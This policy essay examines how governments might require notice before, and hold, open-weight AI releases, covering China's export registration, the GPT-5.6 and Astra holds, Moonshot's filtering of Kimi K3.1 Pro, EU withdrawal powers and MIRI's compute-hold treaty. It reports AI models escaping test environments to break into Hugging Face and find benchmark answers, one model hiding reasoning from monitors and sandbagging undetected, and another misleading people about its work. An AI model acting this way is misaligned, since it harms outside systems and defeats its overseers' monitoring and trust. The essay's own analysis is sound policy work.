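The draft catalogue is not binding until the ministries adopt it, but the announcement imposed a registration duty immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must use the ministry's online system to register any transfer of a technology on the draft list, or any licence to use one abroad. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. A company therefore could not avoid registration by rushing to finish a transfer after the announcement, whereas a procedure like the American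 one for drugs, with 30 days' warning, would give it time to do so.

This is close to an emergency listing, because a draft creates an immediate duty and the permanent decision comes later. The immediate burden is much lighter, though, since the company has to register rather than stop. The interim duty ends when the new catalogue takes effect. A weakness of the announcement is that, unlike a temporary American drug listing, the duty has no fixed expiry date if the ministries never finish the catalogue.

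Companies complied quickly. By October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered, according to a state-linked social media account quoted in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax confirmed its registration in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing the next day. The filing covers open-source release and overseas licensing of models the company had recently released and some it expected to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). So at least one developer believed that publishing weights requires registration.

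AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, but MiniMax described only a completed registration. If the ministry cleared several models within a week, including some not yet released, it probably did not test them in depth. Registration may still be valuable, because officials learn what is coming and whom to call. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a founder of a start-up that sells AI abroad described another benefit, saying that companies previously had to judge for themselves what the law allowed and that many were cautious as a result.

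### Why Beijing has preferred tiers to a ban

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider the release of K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investment, and undercut expensive American services. Cheung and Wang add that published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to leading models, and let banks, ministries and the army run those models offline.

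An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models has little effect on Chinese security, since most people lack the computing power to deploy them at a threatening scale and the United States already has better models. This argument is reasonable for mass use and rival states but weaker for crime, since a gang could rent the computing power.

Chinese scholars have proposed regulating AI models according to their risk. At a court-sponsored meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models should only have to file with a regulator, while advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Under his plan, developers would not normally publish models that bear directly on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publication of any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological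 or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. The October draft's mix of free, restricted and prohibited exports is close to Chen's plan, and its entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities resemble part of Huang's.

### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro was the first prominent test of the new duty. Moonshot launched the model eight days after the announcement, early on October 24 Beijing time, and said it would publish the weights by November 4, according to 金融界's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro，完整模型权重计划11月4日前开放* (2026). It published them on November 4 in American time zones, when it was already November 5 in Beijing.

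There is no public report that Moonshot registered the model before releasing it, but this does not show that it broke the rule. Registration takes place on the ministry's own system, and the public knows about the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations only through a state-linked account and MiniMax's duty to its shareholders. Moonshot may have registered quietly or decided that the draft did not cover the model. It could have argued, for instance, that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, whose weights were already public. That would be a generous reading of the draft, because the new weights were not public and Moonshot says it greatly increased the compute for this later training. If further training did not count as a new technology, a developer could publish a weak base model and then release stronger versions without registering them.

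The case also shows that when notification is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer complied, so they cannot judge whether the rule works. The ministry could publish the name of each registered model and the date, and keep the technical details secret.

The consultation on the draft closed on November 15, and no report of its adoption had appeared by early December. The previous revision took 194 days, from a draft on January 2, 2025 to a final version on July 15, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. On the same timetable, the AI entries would become final in late April 2027. The best hosted models lead comparable open ones by roughly the length of that process, so without the interim duty the ministry could miss an entire generation of models while it deliberated.

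### How notification fails

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. This happened with chips. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of advanced chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut to 400. The government took about a year to close the gap. If AI developers did the same, an authority would see a cluster of models with declared compute or size slightly under the limit. It could check some of the declarations with the formula above, but only if it knew the amount of training data.

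Thresholds also become outdated without anyone trying to evade them. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A threshold that covered only the best models when a legislature chose it would by then miss new models just as capable as those.

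A compute threshold can miss capable models such as DeepSeek-R1. By DeepSeek's account, R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold, yet R1 was only 130 days behind the first comparable proprietary model. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows about the model. An authority can detect such misses by regularly testing prominent models that nobody notified. If they do as well on dangerous tasks as the notified ones, the threshold is too high.

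Late and thin notices are harder to prevent, because a developer racing competitors may not know its release date until a few days before. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities and limits of its significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. The promise was voluntary, and Google hosted the model, so it could still have changed or withdrawn it. A report three weeks after the release of an open-weight model would be of no use to an emergency rule. A binding notice period would help if the penalty were large enough, but SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

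Finally, some people who create dangerous models will fall outside any notification rule. A person who trains a public model to be better at hacking may use a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute, so most modified versions will not lead to a notice. It is more realistic to ask the original developer, before release, how dangerous the model becomes after further training that uses little compute.

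### Whether open-weight models should be exempt

The American exemption covers the releases that nobody can undo, which looks odd at first. Its scope is uncertain. Hess reports an exemption for American open-weight models, while Mark MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, thinks Chinese ones are exempt too. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which were resisting proposed export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models.

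Supporters have some good arguments. A review focused on safeguards achieves little for a model whose users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. An American rule would not stop a Chinese company from publishing, so it might only delay American developers and send their customers to Kimi or Qwen. Open models also usually trail hosted ones by several months, so the government may already have reviewed a hosted model with the same abilities. Requiring developers to notify the government before publishing also raises free-speech concerns that do not arise in the same way when a company sells a service.

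MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or further training. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts. A better reply is that removable safeguards are a reason to change the content of the review rather than skip it. The government should review what the model can do without the safeguards, and such a review is useful only before release.

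Meta's plans show how the exemption works. In August the company disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, had got into another company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta intended to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If Meta had kept the new version on its own servers, where it could fix faults after release, the review would have applied. Publishing the weights would exempt the model from review, even though any fault would then be permanent.

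The competitive argument is much stronger against a ban or a long delay than against a notice requirement. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can fill in a form and give testers access, and a threshold would exempt universities and most start-ups. The burden would grow if every notice delayed release, so a drafter could reserve delays for models that do well on tests of dangerous skills.

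American notice rules would still do little about a Chinese release unless the developer wanted access to the American market enough to comply. MacCarthy would make that access conditional on a safety review for every model, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic, and he thinks the exemption gives up bargaining power with China. He may overestimate how much a company that releases its weights for free needs the American market, although Moonshot sells hosted access and commercial licences. But the US government would find it hard to ask China for early warning of Moonshot's next Kimi model while asking for none from Meta.

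## Holding a release while it is reviewed

Notice gives an authority time to test a model, but the developer can still release it on schedule unless someone has the power or influence to stop it. A *deployment hold* is an order or agreement that delays or narrows a release while the model is under review. It usually starts with an interim restriction that limits use to testers and perhaps a few named customers. The testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the developer fixes what it can. The authority then allows the release, allows a narrower one, or refuses.

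A hold can cover all access or only the weights. In a weight-only hold, the developer sells the model as a hosted service and keeps the weights on its own servers until the review ends. Most customers can use the model right away, and the developer learns how people try to misuse it. The developer releases the weights a few weeks late if the review finds nothing, and can still withdraw the model if the review finds something serious.

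A weight-only hold doesn't suit every case. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its records to an outside company has to wait for the weights, and a university that trains a model may have no servers to host it. The hold also does nothing to prevent misuse of the hosted version, so a model that is dangerous even behind safeguards needs a full hold.

The table lists the main holds on releases in 2026. No law clearly required any of them.

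| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | General access | 13 days | OpenAI, at the US government's request | General release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release and parts of development | 27 days | OpenAI, under its own safety policy | Release with limits on hacking tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No end date announced | OpenAI | Delay or cancellation (reports differ) |
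| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights only | 12 days | Moonshot | Release of weights trained on filtered data |

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On June 24, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, and describes it as the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

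The preview began on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed the names of possible partners and the government gave feedback on them. About 20 partners got access. Quartz (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration then approved a general release, which began on July 9.

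The legal basis for the hold was thin. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on June 2, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies had not yet built the review process the order called for. A list of approved customers also goes well beyond early access for testers. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best path to a broad release within weeks, but it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off its best models, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

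The government did not publish its findings, so it is hard to judge what the 13 days achieved. OpenAI had already used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks. In its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself.

Twelve days after the general release, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including Sol, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems to look for benchmark answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for that test. Officials had been deciding which customers could safely use Sol, but restricting customers does not control what a model does inside the developer's laboratory.

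### OpenAI's holds on Astra

In August OpenAI held back a model without a government request. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. On August 7 OpenAI said that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and would therefore slow the model's development and expand testing before any release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

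A model reaches the critical level if it can do either of two things. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the tests behind the company's conclusion that Astra had crossed this threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an assessment led by security experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a file.

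OpenAI then worked on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

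OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results itself. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that monitors check. When told to do badly on a test, Astra could do so undetected. OpenAI released it anyway because it respected safety restrictions better overall. An outside reviewer might have made the same decision, but would have had less to gain from a release.

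On September 28 OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the decision a delay, but Kobie (2026) writes in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI will not release the model publicly. Kobie also cites reports that the model misled people about what it had and had not done.

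This costly decision, made on the eve of the company's annual developer conference, shows that developers will sometimes hold their own products without an order. But OpenAI could have ended either Astra hold at any time, and customers could not make it explain the holds or shorten them.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

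Moonshot then compared the result with a parallel version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's normal defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

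K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been ahead of that model, while the released version was slightly behind it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

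No known law obliged Moonshot to do this. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), China's draft export list, published eight days before the launch, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot had probably decided before the list came out, because eight days is too short to filter the data and retrain such a large model, although it may have known what was coming. Outsiders could test the model in the 12 days between the hosted launch and the release of the weights, but Moonshot itself chose when to release them, and no public rule required it to wait for the test results.

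Filtering should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user can't restore a missing skill just by removing the refusals. In a 2025 experiment, researchers removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens of further training, though they could still use such information when a user put it in the prompt. Moonshot's filtering is probably easier to undo, because it affected only the later stages of training, the model is still excellent at programming, and material about software flaws is plentiful online.

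### What to test before weights go out

A review of a hosted model covers the whole service, including its safeguards, so Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is relevant. It would mean very little if the weights were published, because somebody would soon remove the refusals.

Testers should therefore start with a version that does not refuse, retrain it for the dangerous task, and give it the tools an attacker would have. They should spend at least as much on retraining as a well-funded criminal group could. For K3.1 Pro, they could measure how much training it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%. If that training costs a few thousand dollars, the authority should treat the model as if Moonshot had not filtered it.

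In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of its first large open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. Sam Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. It still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI already sold and rated below its "high" risk level. The company published the weights in August as gpt-oss. A test like this gives only a lower limit on the danger, since attackers may later find better training methods, but it is much more informative than counting how often a model refuses harmful requests.

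An authority also needs a baseline for the results. A group led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford proposed in 2023 that policymakers look at *marginal risk*, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Moonshot made a similar argument when it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is too generous to K3.1 Pro, because the proprietary models come with safeguards and its weights do not. An authority should compare a new open-weight model mainly with older open-weight models, after retraining all of them in the same way.

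Test scores can also overstate a model's capabilities if the model cheats. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Testers should check the logs for this kind of cheating.

All this requires more than an ordinary user's access. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 while it was available only as a hosted service, but retraining a model requires its weights. Few governments have the computers to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the developer may have to do the retraining while officials watch.

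### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, bring in independent experts, and request access to the model and its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

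The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning the products companies build from models. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a hosted model, both mean switching off the service. For open weights, withdrawal could mean deleting the download page and asking other websites to delete theirs.

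It is much less clear what a recall of open weights would involve. A developer could publish a warning, stop supporting the model, and end any commercial agreements like the ones Moonshot requires from large sellers, but it could not disable copies on other people's computers. A sensible reading would require the developer to do what it reasonably can and not fine it for copies that survive. Recall would then add little to withdrawal once the weights are public.

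The power to restrict availability looks more useful when a company launches a hosted service first and promises to release the weights later. Once the service launches, the model is on the European market and the Commission can evaluate it, so it could arguably ask the developer to keep the weights private for the time being. But one of the Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product checks, which requires the authority to state its grounds and normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond. K3's weights came out 11 calendar days after its launch, so the normal response period would have ended after their release. The regulation allows an authority to act before hearing from the company in urgent cases, and the Commission would need to use that exception to put a hold on weights.

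### Wrong holds and wrong releases

An authority can mistakenly hold a safe model, which delays its use by some weeks, or mistakenly allow the release of a dangerous one. A small calculation shows how much the form of release matters.

Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a week. If it is hosted, the authority notices and suspends it after two weeks. If the weights are public, the harm continues for about 100 weeks, until adequate defences are in place. A hold on all access does society 1 unit of harm a week, and a hold on the weights alone does a third of that because most people can use the hosted version. Each review takes three weeks and always gives the right answer.

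| Release | Cost of a wrong hold | Cost of a wrong release | Hold if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Weights | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last column is the harm from a wrong hold divided by the harm from a wrong release. If the tests catch only half of all dangerous models, a hold prevents half as much harm, and the two thresholds double to 30% and 0.2%. I invented the numbers, but moderate changes to them would not close the gap between the two rows. The authority can often allow the release of a hosted model and watch for trouble, but even a slight suspicion justifies holding weights for a short review.

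The figure of 1,000 assumes nobody else will publish a similar model. If another developer would do so eight weeks later, a wrong release adds only eight weeks of harm, or 80 units, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. If an equally dangerous open model is already public, a hold delays the release and prevents almost no harm. K3.1 Pro was close to that position on Moonshot's hacking test.

#### Holds that never end

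The same reasoning seems to justify holding weights forever. After three weeks, and again at every renewal, a cautious official can say that three more weeks would do only 1 unit of harm, while a mistake would do 1,000.

The argument fails because a renewal without new tests only postpones the harm. If the model is dangerous, holding it for three more weeks saves 30 units. At a 1% chance of danger, the average saving is 0.3 units, which is less than the 1 unit lost by renewing. The authority should renew a hold only if the testers expect to learn more, or if the tests have already raised the chance of danger above about 3%. A rule could approximate this by allowing one short renewal for named tests and requiring the authority to publish its reasons for any longer one.

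Repeated holds can also do damage that does not show up in any single case. A developer that loses three weeks on every version may stop publishing weights, or move to a country that does not hold releases for review.

#### Defenders and researchers

An unwarranted hold can cause more than inconvenience. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 preview kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. If an attacker exploits a flaw that a hospital could have found with the held model, the damage may be as permanent as a release.

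The Hugging Face break-in gave supporters of open models a good example. The company used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence. Security teams clearly benefit from having a capable model that they control, but Hugging Face managed with one that was already public. A short hold on the newest weights would deprive a team like this only of the new model's advantage over the best one it already has.

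An authority can further reduce the harm done by a hold by giving defenders early access to the hosted version, with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI planned for Astra. Hosted access is not enough for some safety researchers, who need to examine the weights themselves. They could do so during the hold on the developer's premises or under a confidentiality agreement, although that would favour researchers with good connections.

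#### Favouritism

When officials approve customers one at a time, they can reward friends. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan complained that the government had published no criteria for GPT-5.6 and offered no appeal. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the emerging system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Quartz reported that while the government was deciding who could use OpenAI's model, it was discussing whether to take a stake in the company. There is no evidence that this affected the review, but a reviewer should not be discussing a stake in the company it reviews.

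A weight-only hold avoids some of this because nobody has to choose the customers. Anyone can use the hosted version, and when the hold ends anyone can download the weights. Officials could still go easy on one developer and delay another. The best protection is probably to give every developer the same tests and publish the dates of each review so that competitors can compare them.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

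The argument over open weights intensified in July, just after Kimi K3's launch. On July 24 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By July 28 it had 77, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon.

The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They argued that open weights let more companies take part in the AI economy, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders the same class of tools attackers already use. They also argued that closed systems can fail in ways outside reviewers cannot see. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in three days earlier made this last point more credible.

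Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 that his company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

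Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the hardware people use to run open models, and Meta gives models away, while Anthropic sells hosted access and would gain from rules that slow free competitors.

I think Amodei is right about new, dangerous abilities. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and repairs take months even when defenders have the better tools. The letter is more convincing about older abilities, because attackers already have what they need and a restriction mostly burdens everyone else. A short hold on weights, with early access for defenders, would give each side a good part of what it wants.

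They would still have to settle what happens when an open model fails a test. If failing has no consequence, Amodei's tests only produce information. If the developer may not publish the model, the tests amount to a licensing requirement for releasing weights, which many of the signatories would presumably call premature.

### Prior restraint

In the United States, a compulsory hold could also conflict with the First Amendment. Courts presume that a *prior restraint*, an order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. A research paper is clearly speech, so to block one on security grounds, the government would have to show that publication would create an imminent threat.

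It is unsettled whether model weights count as speech, and the nearest precedents concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish its source code or the paper describing it. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both were speech, partly because programmers write source code in a language that people can read. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts gave a final answer.

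Nobody can read a model's weights in that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law that restricts them because of what they do is not aimed at expression. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code. Another Lawfare essay is more cautious and warns legislators to specify precisely which part of an AI system they are regulating if they want a law to survive in court.

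The first argument seems stronger to me for a model that can write working exploits, because the danger comes from running the model. It is weaker if officials hold a model because they dislike what it tells users about politics, or if they also stop the developer from describing how it works. A drafter should keep these cases apart and write a hold that covers only the weights, so the developer can still publish its paper and criticise the decision.

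Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, in a case about a Maryland board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Under that ruling, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must rule promptly.

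A hold on weights could follow the same pattern. The authority would have 30 days to review a release after receiving a full notice, and would give the developer written reasons within the first week. If it wanted more time, it would have to persuade a judge, who could look at secret evidence in private. If it did nothing, the hold would lapse and the developer could publish. This is stricter on the authority than the American procedure for drugs, which exempts temporary orders from judicial review, but developers, unlike drug sellers, can plausibly claim to be publishing something.

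The GPT-5.6 hold had no published criteria and no appeal. Because OpenAI had agreed to it, neither the company nor its customers had an order to challenge. A developer might well prefer a binding order with a deadline to a request with no deadline.

The government also needs the court to rule quickly. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The case was still on appeal six months later when a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped it. A hold on a model's weights becomes just as pointless once another developer publishes a model with the same ability.

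## Holding training runs and the publication of methods

A deployment hold begins when a model is finished or nearly finished. By then a thief could steal the weights, and the model may already have done damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. An authority could step in earlier. A *compute hold* pauses a training run or limits its computing power. A *publication hold* delays the release of a method, such as a training technique or a way of breaking codes, while defenders prepare.

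### Computing power as a precursor

Drug agencies control ingredients as well as drugs. Pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine, can also be used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006 American shops have had to keep it behind the counter, record each buyer, and sell one person no more than 3.6 grams a day. The rule is enforceable because someone making methamphetamine needs enough pseudoephedrine to be noticed and usually has to get it from a legitimate business.

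Computing power for a large training run is similar. Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to 990 trillion operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. A run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the rough figure for Kimi K3, would need about 7,000 H100s for 90 days. They would cost over $200 million and draw roughly ten megawatts, so an inspector could find and count them. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

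But chips work for years, unlike drug ingredients, which are used up when the drug is made. An authority that controlled only new sales would miss the chips already in data centres, so unlike a pharmacist, it also has to know what chips are used for after they are sold.

### How a compute hold would work

The most detailed public plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would do the monitoring. Scher and colleagues published the latest version in conference proceedings in July 2026, and it keeps the same approach.

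The table gives the training limits in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement and how long 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take to reach each one.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited | Over 6 months |
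| Any training above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Over 5 years |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are also the largest cluster that could stay outside a monitored facility. The agreement converts other chips to "H100-equivalents" based on their speed.

Before a training run that falls between the two main limits, the developer would report its code, data and expected number of operations. Inspectors could examine sensitive data on the developer's premises rather than take copies. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The agency could then ask for checkpoints, which are saved versions of the partly trained model, and pause the run if it found something alarming.

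Pausing a training run is fairly cheap because checkpoints save the work already done. The developer loses time but can use the chips for something else in the meantime. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 7,000 H100s idle for 30 days would cost about $10 million, a small part of the price of the hardware. Testing checkpoints can also give warning of a dangerous capability. K3.1 Pro's hacking ability rose steadily during training, so a tester could have anticipated it. But a partly trained model may not follow instructions well, so testers would need to give it some extra training before they could trust a low score.

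The conditions for resuming are the weakest part of the plan. An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article IV* lets the agency pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until the agency considers them safe to continue, but sets no test or deadline for that decision. A national rule would need both. A pause order could name the ability that caused concern, the test score that would end the pause, and any security improvements the developer must make to protect the weights.

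The earlier draft protected developers from a slow agency at the approval stage by letting a run begin if the agency had not replied within 30 days. But the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, and the developer could only appeal. MIRI now proposes requiring two governments to approve each run, which would give developers even less protection.

### The thirty-day emergency power

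The agreement also contains a provision very close to an emergency listing. The agency's Director-General could change key thresholds immediately, but the change would last no more than 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China.

The earlier draft has the fullest wording. When "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General could change the limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. If a new technique let developers reach a dangerous ability with a tenth of the usual computation, the Director-General could lower the limits that day, and nobody could use a notice period to finish a run first.

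Emergency changes are harder to confirm now than under the earlier draft, which had a council of 15 members who would vote by majority if they could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The present Executive Council has to be unanimous, so either government could end an emergency change by withholding its consent. That makes abuse less likely, but a change could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

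Thirty days is long enough to test a checkpoint and much shorter than the two years a temporary drug listing lasts. The same limit would suit pause orders, which would be renewable only for named tests.

The thirty-day power is useful only if the monitoring already exists, because an authority cannot build all this during an emergency. The earlier draft gave countries 120 days just to find their large clusters and move them into declared facilities, which was probably optimistic.

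### What MIRI wants, and the objections

MIRI designed the agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one would probably lead to human extinction. They want a halt that might last decades, and see protection against hacking and biological weapons as a further benefit. They therefore set their limits far below the notification thresholds in European and Californian law. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the prohibition threshold. An authority that only wanted to pause the occasional dangerous run could use the same procedure with higher limits.

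The paper acknowledges that a halt would give up useful abilities, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. It also argues that a halt has to be worldwide, because it estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A national compute hold would probably have to be much shorter than that to avoid only changing who develops the capability first.

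The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges the common objection that countries would cheat with secret projects. Its plan relies on evidence including chip sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections at short notice. A site with 7,000 chips would be difficult to hide from all of these, but a government could disguise a training run inside a large data centre that also serves ordinary customers. Inspectors would then have to tell training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until someone develops reliable, tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring.

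Others, including the computer scientist Sara Hooker, doubt that training compute tracks risk closely enough for a fixed threshold to work. MIRI proposes letting the agency revise the thresholds, which helps only if somebody notices in time that they are out of date.

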